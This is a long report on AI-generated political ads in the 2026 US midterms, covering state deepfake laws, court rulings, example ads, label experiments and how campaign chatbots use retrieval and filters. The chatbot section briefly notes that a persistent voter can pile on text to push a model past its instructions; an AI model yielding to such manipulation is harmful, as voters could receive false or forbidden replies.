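Suppose a candidate for a state legislature makes a realistic video in which the opponent, in her own face and voice, promises to close the county hospital. She never made that promise. The video is clearly labeled as AI-generated, and the campaign plans to run it in October 2026. The laws of Louisiana, Maryland and Massachusetts each treat this video differently.

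In Louisiana, the notice satisfies the deepfake law, which the state passed in June. It doesn't make the claim about the hospital true, and Langehennig points out that it doesn't excuse violations of other laws. The opponent could still sue for defamation, for example. If the campaign left the notice out and the video damaged her reputation or deceived voters, the people responsible could be imprisoned for up to two years, fined up to $2,000, or both. The local district attorney usually decides whether to prosecute. If the opponent were running for Congress instead, the campaign could omit the notice without breaking this law.

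In Maryland, the notice doesn't make the video legal. The state's ban took effect on 1 June, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. It is still uncertain whether the video would break the law. A prosecutor would have to show that the campaign knowingly or recklessly used a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing someone's vote. That looks easy to prove, but the law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, and it doesn't define harm. Langehennig, in her article for the Kansas Press Association, interprets the law to mean that misleading voters about a candidate doesn't automatically count as harm.

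The Maryland law has the heaviest penalty of the three states, five years in prison, but it may not cover a fairly ordinary fake attack ad. It would apply much more clearly if the opponent in the video told her supporters to vote on Wednesday, the day after the election. A cautious lawyer would still advise against the hospital video, since few campaigns want to risk that penalty to be the test case for an undefined word.

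Massachusetts had no deepfake law. The House passed two bills in February 2026, one against maliciously deceptive media within 90 days of an election and another requiring labels. Both were still in the Senate in late August, and Curi and Deehan thought a law was unlikely by Election Day. A Republican candidate for governor had already used an AI clone of Governor Maura Healey's voice in an Instagram ad. No deepfake law would stop a campaign in Massachusetts from running the hospital video, with or without the notice, but defamation law and the platforms' own labeling rules would still apply.

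### The federal position

Federal law gives a campaign little more guidance. In 2023, Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, for a rule on deceptive AI ads. The FEC declined to write one in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

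That ban is narrower than its name suggests. It forbids federal candidates and their agents from pretending to speak or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and it separately forbids anyone from raising money through such a pretense. A robocall in an opponent's cloned voice that claims to come from the opponent's campaign fits the first part well. An attack ad that shows the opponent saying something invented but ends with the real sponsor's name is harder to fit. One can argue that the ad speaks for the opponent by putting words in their mouth, or that it doesn't because the sponsor has told viewers who is speaking. The FEC's interpretation left that question to individual cases.

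The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to make a rule, issue an advisory opinion or open an investigation. It fell below four members at the end of April 2025, so it could do these things in 2026 only if the Senate confirmed new members. Even a full commission would have struggled to propose a rule, take public comment and adopt the rule between the summer and November.

No federal rule on AI-generated political ads arrived in time for the midterms. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* noted in June that federal law did not yet regulate these ads, and Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* still reported no federal rules. Congress had considered narrower bills, including one summarized by NCSL against deceptive AI audio in paid political messages, but had not passed a general standard. Carroll correctly predicted in July that campaigns would get no help from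 Washington soon.

### The rulings in California and Hawaii

State laws face a different obstacle, the First Amendment. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Judges readily accept fair elections as a compelling interest, so the cases tend to depend on whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

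California's law, AB 2839, banned certain deceptive election content for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days after it. Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as Mr Reagan, sued on the day the governor signed it. He had made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel." In August 2025 he blocked it permanently. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that Mendez accepted the state's interest but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect it, and that the law both censored and compelled speech.

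*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to a lack of exemptions for satire, which isn't quite right for California. AB 2839 did exempt satire, but only if the satirist labeled it as manipulated, which raised the issue of compelled speech. The judge's objection is therefore broader than the guide suggests, since adding an exemption that depends on a label won't necessarily fix such a law.

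Mendez also stopped California from enforcing a second law, AB 2655, against X and Rumble. The law required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. He relied on Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post, and didn't decide whether the law violated free speech. The Section 230 reasoning doesn't help a campaign, because a campaign makes its own ads. California appealed in September 2025, and in June 2026 NCSL's data still listed the state's law as struck down.

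Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 in January 2026 after a challenge by The Babylon Bee, a Christian satire site. The law banned recklessly distributing deceptive media from February to November of election years if doing so risked harming a candidate's reputation or chances or changing how people voted. Media with a disclaimer was exempt. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces the law's text. Park ruled that the state had less restrictive ways to reach its goal, and a passage of her order quoted in The Washington Times (2026) mentions digital and political literacy among them.

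That passage is a problem for disclaimer rules in other states. Any state could teach its residents to recognize deepfakes, and if that possibility is enough to defeat one of these rules, few would survive a challenge. But the ruling came from a single district court, and other judges don't have to follow it. Hawaii's law was also unusually broad, since it applied for most of a year and its penalties included jail.

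### Why Minnesota's ban is still in force

Minnesota's prohibition is stricter than Hawaii's law, because adding a notice doesn't exempt an ad from it, but it has survived in court for procedural reasons. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in September 2024. In January 2025 the court refused to block the law, as their lawyers recount in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). It found that the law didn't cover Kohls's videos, because he had labeled them as parody. Franson could sue because she had shared an unlabeled copy, but she had waited too long to ask for an emergency order against a law she had voted for in 2023. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the decision in February 2026 and later declined to rehear the case.

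As part of the state's defense, Attorney General Keith Ellison submitted an expert declaration on the dangers of deepfakes that cited a nonexistent journal article. The expert had used ChatGPT. The judge threw out the declaration and wrote that Ellison had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what he filed, which is close to Carroll's rule that a campaign is responsible for every message.

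X, Elon Musk's social media company, brought a second case. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing for its Section 230 claim, FindLaw reports. Standing requires a real injury or a credible threat of one. The ruling left X's First Amendment claim open, and X amended its lawsuit. By late September 2026 Ellison was asking the court to dismiss the amended lawsuit too, arguing that X still hadn't shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

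No court has decided whether Minnesota's ban is constitutional, so a campaign there has to obey it for now. The Eighth Circuit is sometimes receptive to such claims. In August 2026 it exempted a conservative group, the Minnesota Voters Alliance, from a different Minnesota law against election misinformation, as Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) reported.

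### Enforcement in 2026

Officials or candidates in Montana and Vermont used the new laws in 2026, and a judge in each state intervened before the election.

Montana's case began with mailers that used AI-generated pictures to criticize state legislators. Accountability in State Government, a political action committee run by former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sent them. Some showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, according to the committee's lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Three legislators filed complaints, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* reported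 that Chris Gallus, Montana's commissioner of political practices, planned to dismiss the complaints against Bartel because he considered the mailers satire rather than deepfakes.

Judge Susan Watters nevertheless found that Bartel and his committee had good reason to fear enforcement, and in mid-September she barred the state from applying the law to their AI ads (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). Montana's law requires disclaimers on negative ads with AI content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). An ad that used AI to flatter a candidate would not need one. Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a column on a conservative site, identifies this difference in treatment as the judge's concern. Courts call it viewpoint discrimination and are even more hostile to it than to other limits on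 content. The order protected only Bartel and his committee, so every other campaign in Montana still had to follow the law in October.

Vermont's law was about three months old when Hank Poitras, who posts as Planet Hank, published an AI video of Representative Becca Balint on 7 June. The video shows her making arrogant statements and one of her Republican challengers scooping her up in a backhoe and dropping her into a dumpster. Five days later, the office of Attorney General Charity Clark told Poitras he was under investigation, according to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. The video appeared 149 days before the general election, so it fell within Vermont's 90-day window only because of the August primary.

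Poitras sued, arguing that nobody could take the video for real and that the investigation was political because Clark and Balint are both Democrats, according to News From The States' *Content creator Planet Hank sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe*. He has a reasonable argument under the statute, which the Vermont Legislature limited to media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic recording. The dumpster scene hardly qualifies, though the invented statements might. A judge had blocked the investigation by mid-September, according to *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026), an article on another conservative site.

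In another challenge, The Babylon Bee sued New Mexico in August over its disclaimer rule. Its lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) told the court that the Bee had posted a satirical state travel ad containing AI content and would not add the disclaimer.

No fine, prosecution or court-ordered removal over a deepfake in the general election campaign has come to light. Yet by early September the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI during the cycle, and about seven in ten, or roughly 115, carried no AI disclosure. Many of the undisclosed ads were probably legal, because the count includes harmless uses of AI and ads in states without a disclosure rule. Complaints can also take months, so some cases may still appear.

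The two known cases reflect poorly on the laws. Both concerned material that looks a lot like satire, from a small committee and an individual, while the parties' expensive and realistic fakes drew no known penalty. Enforcement also gives a defendant the credible threat of prosecution needed to challenge a law in court, which X lacked in Minnesota. A state that never uses its law may therefore keep it longer, which gives attorneys general an odd incentive not to enforce it. A campaign should not rely on non-enforcement, because Bartel and Poitras both spent months of an election year in court, and few campaigns could manage that even if they were sure to win.

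### The uses of AI these laws do not reach

Carroll's July column argued that deepfake laws miss most of what campaigns do with AI. The typical statute supports him. It applies to an image, recording or video that falsely shows a real person and looks genuine, which leaves out the following:

- **Drafting text.** If AI writes a fundraising email with a false claim about an opponent, the law treats it like one that a staff member typed.
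- **Chatbots that text with voters.** A message with the wrong polling place doesn't depict anyone.
- **Data analysis.** Summarizing polls, sorting a voter file or choosing whom to contact produces nothing for a viewer to mistake for a real recording.
- **Images without a real person.** A fabricated street riot usually falls outside a law about depicting candidates, although broader rules on AI in ads may require a notice.

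There are limited exceptions. Louisiana's law on campaign calls requires a disclosure at the start of any call that uses AI to reproduce a public figure's voice, with civil fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation. A campaign whose phone agent uses a clone of its own candidate's voice should assume the law covers its calls, even though the candidate agreed. Maryland's top election administrator must publicly correct credibly reported misinformation about voting procedures, which could include a chatbot's wrong answer, though the correction might come too late for a voter who relied on that answer.

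Carroll's claim also fits the AAPC survey, since deepfake statutes don't cover drafting or summarizing, the uses that consultants most often called valuable. But other laws may cover those uses. Shapanka argues that campaigns, their vendors and AI developers have to manage the risks under older rules written for other problems. A false email can still be defamatory, and state limits on the use of voter records apply whether a person or a program reads the records.

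Legislatures also had reasons to limit their laws to deepfakes. A realistic fake of a candidate is about the strongest case for restricting political speech, and judges have still blocked several deepfake laws. Requiring a notice on every AI-drafted email would affect far more speech with a weaker justification. A ban on wrong voting instructions is easier to justify, because a false date or address can keep someone from voting. But many laws against false voting information punish only people who know it is false, and a campaign whose chatbot invents a polling place usually doesn't know about the error until a voter complains.

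## Deciding whether to run an AI-generated ad and how to label it

Legal advice settled only part of the decision on an AI-generated ad. Georgia had no deepfake law, and most states that had one allowed such ads if they carried a notice. A campaign manager still had to decide whether to run the ad and how visible to make the notice.

### The ads, from November 2025 to October 2026

In November 2025 the Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, posted a video of Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff saying things he never said. The campaign animated his official portrait and added an AI imitation of his voice. The fake Ossoff says he just voted to keep the government shut down and wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." The video carried a small AI notice, but phone users could see it only if they opened the video full screen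 and tapped again to remove a caption, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution column *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025). The columnist had heard about the video from a friend who couldn't believe Ossoff would talk like that. Collins's campaign didn't apologize and planned to make more. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that Ossoff's campaign promised not to fabricate its opponents' words.

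Another Georgia ad from the same month used no real person's likeness. Keep Georgia Strong, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money but can't coordinate with a candidate), supported Chris Carr for governor with an ad in which two AI-generated sports podcasters chatted about the race. The ad had no AI notice. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Politically Georgia* (2025), an operative compared the AI hosts to hired actors. The comparison is fair, since viewers don't usually expect a notice when an ad uses actors.

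In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign started the year with an ad that used AI to show Senator John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett. The narrator says they are opponents in public but "perfectly in step" in private, and the AI material is labeled as satire in small type at the end. In February, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, mixed AI clips of Governor Abigail Spanberger into real footage of a speech. The fake Spanberger talks about bringing in "commie socialist Marxism." The line is absurd, but the real footage around it makes the fake clips harder to spot.

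Cornyn's campaign responded in March with a video of Paxton in a convertible beside women marked "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2," a reference to allegations of infidelity. Deseret News reported that the video had no AI notice. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns*, Caldwell (2026) describes what seems to be the same video, set to a parody of the B-52s' "Love Shack," and reports that the band demanded that the campaign stop using the song.

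The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released its video of the Democrat James Talarico the same month. In it, he appears to read old posts aloud, including one that calls radicalized white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat. His campaign said the deepfakes misled Texans, and the NRSC replied that Democrats were panicking at Talarico's own words. Reuters and Caldwell both describe a small "AI generated" label in a corner of the picture, but Deseret News reported that the ad had no disclosure. Its reporter may have overlooked the label or seen a copy without it.

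In May, Kentucky voters saw a deepfake of Representative Thomas Massie in a "throuple" with the Democrats Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026). A political action committee called MAGA KY sponsored the ad, according to *Winner selection* (2026), an online review of campaign ads that relies on other outlets' reporting. Massie's campaign reposted the ad to condemn it. A committee supporting Massie had spent nearly $2 million on AI-driven attacks against his primary opponent, Ed Gallrein. Gallrein won, but the result is poor evidence that the deepfake worked, because there were AI attacks on both sides and nearly $33 million in advertising and media spending.

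The general-election ads included both jokes and very inflammatory material. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, describes several for Axios:

- **Georgia Senate.** Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, showed Ossoff getting beauty treatments to mock his reported spending on hair and makeup. It disclosed no AI use. Ossoff said the ad should come down immediately.
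- **Michigan Senate.** The super PAC Front Line Action put the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed in a fabricated family photo with the podcaster Hasan Piker, and at a board game with a "Death to America" card. A written and a spoken notice disclosed the AI. The group said it had based the ad on El-Sayed's public statements and on documented reporting.
- **New York governor.** One ad from Bruce Blakeman's campaign has a Tooth Fairy who can't afford to work in Kathy Hochul's New York. Another says on screen that the campaign asked AI for a truthful Hochul ad, then shows her at an upscale dinner and outside a police precinct, where a man offers her crack.
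- **Pennsylvania governor.** In Stacy Garrity's ad, a fake Governor Josh Shapiro announces that AI made the ad, then boasts of fast-tracking data centers after getting $5 million in contributions. Shapiro's spokesman called it dishonest.
- **Texas Senate.** Paxton's campaign showed Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon and reciting an invented version of Genesis. Talarico said such videos lie about a candidate.
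- **Kentucky's 6th District.** No Going Back PAC used several deepfakes of the Democrat Zach Dembo. In one he just stares into the camera. "I did not expect them to lie about my appearance," Dembo said.

### How many ads used AI

These ads are known because reporters wrote about them, so they are a poor guide to how common AI was. The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), which includes an ad if it carried an AI disclosure, if the press or the tracking firm AdImpact reported AI in it, or if a coder suspected AI and the team confirmed it. The spending figures are AdImpact's estimates.

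In May the project had found 33 ads, with spending that Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) puts at $19.7 million or more. By early September it had found 164 ads and almost $80 million in spending. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that the totals had reached 220 ads in 34 states and $137 million by 11 October. Republicans paid for 81 percent of the ads and Democrats for 12 percent. The $187 million that Deck reported after the vote suggests that spending kept growing until the end of the campaign.

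The project describes its total as an undercount, because convincing AI content can go unnoticed. Its October list, in which 27 percent of ads had a disclaimer, probably overstates the true share, because labeled ads are easy to find by searching for disclaimers, while an unlabeled ad has to look artificial or catch a reporter's attention. In September, unlabeled ads made up 69 percent of the ads but 78 percent of the spending, an average of roughly $550,000 per ad without a disclaimer and $350,000 per ad with one.

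The project found less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads in 2024, but that baseline is less certain because AI ads were hard to identify that year. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, complained of limited data and a lack of transparency in ad disclosures. Better searching may explain some of the rise since then, but is unlikely to explain most of an increase this large.

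A second study, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), looked at what candidates publish themselves, including ordinary social media posts. It gathered websites, emails and X posts from a pool of 12,977 candidates in elections from 2023 to 2025. An AI model flagged 6.1 percent of about 104,000 images on X as AI-generated. Two of the researchers checked 505 posts with flagged images and found no AI disclosure from the candidate or from X on any of them.

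The detector makes too many mistakes for this finding to be strong evidence. In a test on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-generated, it wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of the set, or about one in ten of the genuine images. At that rate, false alarms alone would exceed the number of campaign images it flagged. Its error rate there must have been lower, but some of the 505 images were probably ordinary pictures that needed no label.

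### What a viewer could mistake for fact

An approval rule for AI ads works better if it depends on what a viewer might wrongly believe after seeing the ad. A rule that treats every AI ad alike will be too strict for an ad with the Tooth Fairy or too lax for one with a fake confession.

Some ads are open parody. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes a July ad in which Gavin Newsom operates a robotic machine that picks California's next governor. Few viewers will believe that, or that Cornyn and Crockett went dancing. The reviewer can accept the fake images and check the claim behind the joke. Paxton's ad alleges that Cornyn secretly sides with a Democrat, and the campaign should be able to support that from his record, as it would for a mailer. The reviewer should also check the music rights and watch a few seconds of the ad on their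 own, because people repost clips without the part that makes the joke obvious.

The NRSC's Talarico video is harder to judge because it shows a fabricated Talarico reading posts he really wrote. Viewers could wrongly believe he recently stood before a Texas flag and read them out with a smile, and the smile affects how the words come across. The fake Talarico also adds "So true. So true," which looks like the committee's commentary rather than part of any post, so the NRSC can't quite claim that voters are hearing only his own words. The reviewer of such an ad needs the original posts with their dates and context, and should cut everything the person didn't write.

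Consent makes a fabricated performance much easier to defend. Bobby Rush, a former Illinois congressman whose voice had been weakened by cancer, endorsed Jesse Jackson Jr. in an ad before the March primary. Caldwell reports that Rush starts in his natural voice, explains that he asked the producers to use AI, and continues in the AI-altered one, so viewers know what is artificial and why. Some may still dislike it. In an AAPC Foundation poll that Greenwood cites, 84 percent of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate.

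Invented speech deserves the strictest rule, and a campaign should normally refuse to run an ad that contains it. In the same poll, 95 percent said a campaign shouldn't make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. The Collins video started with a real vote but added contempt for farmers that Ossoff never expressed. Even if a label tells viewers that the video is fake, they may still assume that Ossoff said the words somewhere and that the campaign only illustrated them, as the NRSC did with Talarico's posts. If a campaign considers an exception, the reviewer can rewrite each invented line as a narrator's accusation and ask whether the campaign could prove it. Garrity's ad would need evidence about the contributions and the timing of the data center decisions, while the Collins video's line about farms on Instagram would probably fail this test.

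The same strict rule should cover invented scenes, even silent ones. A fabricated family photo is a claim about whom El-Sayed spends time with, and viewers have no reason to suspect that the occasion never happened.

Scott Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, thinks AI is the wrong thing to regulate. In an NPR story by Jackson (2026), he argues that deceptive content is equally objectionable whether it is made with AI, Photoshop or an actor. He has a good point, and a campaign can hold an actor's impression of an opponent to the same standards as an AI-generated one. AI matters mostly because it makes convincing fakes quick and cheap to produce, so campaigns will be tempted to use them more often.

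### What the label experiments found

*In Disclaimers We Trust*, which Brennen's team published in 2024, reports one of the two main experiments on AI labels in political ads. About a thousand people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. They watched two online ads for fictional county commission candidates, some apparently Republican, some Democratic and some with no clear party. The ads carried no label, Michigan's label or Florida's label. Michigan requires its label on deceptive uses of AI, and the wording states that technical means "manipulated" the video and that it "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur." Florida requires its label on all uses, and the wording states that generative AI created the video in whole or in part. Participants then rated the ads' accuracy and the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness.

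Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the labels hurt the candidates who used AI. The effects were small, partly because many viewers didn't notice the label, and appeared only when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or to none. He thinks this is because people already rated the other party's candidates so low that a label couldn't lower their ratings much further. In his view, ads do little to change votes and more to mobilize supporters and raise money, so the labels hurt candidates among the people their ads are most likely to influence.

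When attack ads had no label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding a label significantly lowered ratings of the attacker but didn't measurably change ratings of the target. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who studies deepfakes, similarly told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading voters.

The AAPC Foundation presented the second experiment in March 2026. The foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026) calls it the first controlled study of its kind led by practitioners. The researchers made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate from the same script, one without AI and one that used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," and recorded their reactions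 moment by moment.

Approval of the ad's message fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers paid more attention at that point but became more skeptical. A disclaimer in large type measurably reduced trust, while many viewers didn't notice one in small type. Viewers who knew more about technology were less likely to lose trust. The disclaimer also hurt the version made without AI, so its wording must have caused at least part of the drop.

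There are reasons to be careful with this study. The magazine's account gives neither the sample size nor the size of the fall in approval, so a manager can't weigh that loss against the money AI would save. AAPC's members make political ads and would benefit from looser labeling rules. The foundation chose the most generic wording that state laws require, but it includes "manipulated," which Brennen thinks "communicates a lot." Viewers of the ad made without AI were falsely told that someone had manipulated or generated it, so their distrust was reasonable. A milder notice such as "AI helped make this ad" might lower approval less.

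Even so, the main finding fits other research. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. In commercial advertising, by contrast, the research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on video ads and found no decline in any measure of performance, according to TV Technology's *Study*. Political viewers may react differently because they already suspect that campaigns want to fool them, or MediaScience's labels may have been gentler. Campaigns would do well to test their own label before assuming it will hurt their ads.

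### The price of an honest label

If a label that people notice reduces trust in the sponsor and a faint one has little effect, as these results suggest, a campaign that wants to win will choose the faint one. A prominent label hurts the sponsor to benefit viewers, many of whom will never vote for its candidate. The cycle's ads are consistent with this, from the notice hidden under a caption in Collins's video to the small mark that Deseret News seems to have missed. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) also describes an "implied truth effect" in research on warnings, in which people find items without a warning more credible when other items carry one. A campaign that labels its ads honestly could therefore make an opponent's unlabeled fake look more genuine.

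Consultants' ethical views may offset some of this. In AAPC's member survey, 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic ones thought it ethical to produce a whole ad with AI and not disclose it, FiftyPlusOne reports. With disclosure, the figures were 68 and 56 percent. Yet most of the ads that Wesleyan found had no disclaimer. The consultants who answered the survey may not be the ones who made the ads, and consultants may not act on their ethical views in a close race.

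It is reasonable for voters to penalize the use of AI when an ad makes someone appear to say something they never said. A penalty is less reasonable for an ad like Rush's, or for a campaign that used AI to remove background noise, because a viewer who sees only the word "manipulated" can't tell these uses from a fake confession.

Uniform labels are a better response. If a law or an industry standard fixed the words, type size and time on screen, no campaign could gain by shrinking its label, and viewers would learn what the label means. For example, a bill that Representative Shontel Brown proposed in October 2026 would require a standard disclaimer or an "AI" symbol similar to the copyright sign on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues. The penalty might remain, but it would fall on using AI rather than on disclosing it. This works only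 if most campaigns comply, because otherwise unlabeled ads keep their advantage.

The standard would also need clear wording, which Brennen's experiment shows is hard to choose. People who saw Michigan's label, which doesn't mention AI, tended to guess that someone had used video editing. Florida's label mentions AI but doesn't tell viewers whether the events happened. Viewers of the El-Sayed ad likewise learn from its prominent notice only that AI created some or all of the ad, so they could still mistake the family photo for a polished version of a real one. A label based on the kind of content would be more useful, such as "His posts are real. This video is not" for the Talarico ad or "He never said this" for the Ossoff video. Few campaigns would volunteer to use the second label, and that reluctance is a good reason not to make an ad that needs it.

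A campaign can also disclose its use of AI and explain the reason within the ad, as Rush did. Nobody has tested whether this reduces the penalty. Jackson lost his primary, though we can't learn much about why from one endorsement ad.

### The manager's choice

Suppose a campaign manager has an AI ad ready and can run it with a prominent label, run it with a faint one, or replace it with real footage.

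The case for the prominent label is strongest for parody and for uses that are easy to explain. Viewers already know a Tooth Fairy ad is fake, so they probably won't resent being told, although neither experiment tested parody. The campaign can also answer complaints by pointing to the label on screen. Labeling a realistic attack is likely to reduce trust among the candidate's own supporters, though probably only slightly, based on the 2024 evidence. A super PAC has less to lose because its name isn't on the ballot. This may help explain why Front Line Action could label the El-Sayed ad so openly, and a candidate's campaign may not be able to do the same without losing trust.

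Many viewers miss a faint label, so a campaign that uses one avoids most of the penalty with voters and can still say that it disclosed. A faint label may even be legal in a state that doesn't prescribe the size of the notice. But the people most likely to look for it are reporters and the opponent's staff, and if the label seems hidden, they can criticize that as well as the ad. The NRSC labeled its Talarico video, but a newspaper still reported that it hadn't, so it got little credit for disclosing. No experiment has measured how voters react to a sponsor when they find out later that they missed the label, so a manager can't know whether that reaction would hurt the campaign more than the small, known penalty for a clear label.

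Using real footage avoids the need for an AI label and any argument over whether the event happened. But real footage can take longer and cost more to get, and it may not exist. Strategists told Reuters that AI videos save time and money and can be persuasive, which matters to a campaign with a week left and no film crew. Real footage can also mislead if an editor cuts it unfairly, so someone still has to check the ad against the full recording.

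For attacks on an opponent's record, though, real material is usually better, because the opponent's actual words are the evidence. The NRSC could have shown Talarico's posts on screen, with their dates, while a narrator read them. Collins could have used the record of Ossoff's vote and a farmer who objected to it. Either ad would probably have spread less widely than the deepfake. FiftyPlusOne suspects that AI ads serve partly to excite online supporters and bring in donations, and a manager who needs money may value that more than a few points of trust. In that case, an obvious parody with a large label can attract supporters and donations without spreading a false quotation.

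## Limiting what a campaign chatbot can tell voters

Campaign staff can review an ad before it runs, but a chatbot writes each reply after a voter asks a question. Tom Carroll of Convos told NPR that his company's system answers within 30 seconds and in any language. Staff therefore can't approve each reply, and have to decide in advance which subjects the chatbot may discuss, where it gets its facts, and when it should hand the conversation to a person.

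### From the first text to the reply

A person chooses whom to text, usually from the voter file, and nearly always writes the opening message. Convos advises clients to keep this message to a sentence, an introduction and a question. The language model isn't used until someone replies, and the software should first check whether the voter wants the texts to stop. Convos's system honors opt-outs and can recognize one from context, according to Campaigns & Elections. This helps because many annoyed people won't type the exact word "STOP."

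CBS News describes a campaign chatbot as a language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, loaded with campaign-approved material and instructions. That is probably more accurate than saying the chatbot is "trained" on the candidate's material, as vendors and reporters often do. Retraining a model for every candidate would cost a lot and still wouldn't make it repeat the candidate's positions reliably. Engineers normally use retrieval-augmented generation instead, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

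Before any voter writes in, software cuts the approved material, such as speeches, policy pages and event listings, into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. It then converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a voter asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and retrieves the few passages with the closest numbers. A voter who asks about rent can then get an answer from a passage that mentions only housing costs.

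Next, the software combines the campaign's instructions, the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the new question into one block of text for the model. The campaign might instruct the model to answer only from the passages, keep to two sentences and make no promises. The model still writes its reply one likely word after another, but the passages make it much more likely to use the campaign's own wording.

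Before the reply goes out, a filter checks the question, the draft, or both. The filter can be a list of forbidden words, a small program that sorts messages into categories, or a second language model that compares the draft with the passages. Depending on the result, the system sends the draft, declines with a fixed message, or passes the conversation to a person. Vendors may arrange these steps differently or leave some out, so a campaign has reason to ask which ones its product includes.

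### Why some errors still get through

Restricting the chatbot's sources to approved material keeps out hostile blog posts and platforms the candidate has dropped, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in its original training. If the passages it is given don't answer a question, the model can still produce a plausible answer. The chatbot will also repeat any mistakes in the approved material.

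Retrieval gives the model the right facts only if the closest passage is also the right one. A question about a candidate's tax plan may bring up last year's version because the wording is nearly identical. Even with the right source, a model can write something the source doesn't support. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) mentions a study for The New York Times in which Google's AI summaries often cited pages that didn't back up their claims, with error rates of 37 to 56 percent depending on the model. Those summaries used the open web to answer general questions. A chatbot with fifty pages of campaign documents has an easier task and should do much better, but it can still misstate what the documents say.

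Instructions can discourage promises, legal advice and insults. But an instruction is just more text that affects the model's calculation of the next word, so it makes a forbidden reply unlikely, not impossible. A persistent voter can add a lot of text that makes such a reply more likely.

The filter can stop a finished reply, but a stricter filter that lets fewer false answers through also blocks more good ones, and the refusals annoy voters. If the filter is also a language model, it may miss errors that the first model made.

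Even a low error rate can mean many wrong answers. Suppose the model drafts a false answer to 5 percent of factual questions and the filter catches four out of five of them. One percent of the answers would still be false, so a program with 20,000 conversations and two factual questions in each would give voters 400 wrong answers. A campaign should ask its vendor for the actual rates.

Escalating a conversation to staff avoids the model altogether, but someone has to be available to answer. In his earlier Campaigns & Elections column on replies, Carroll told campaigns to plan for this work "before volume hits." If 5 percent of the 20,000 conversations need a person and the program lasts 20 days, staff have to answer 50 a day. At five minutes each, that takes more than four hours a day, and the questions will bunch up after each round of texts and just before the election.

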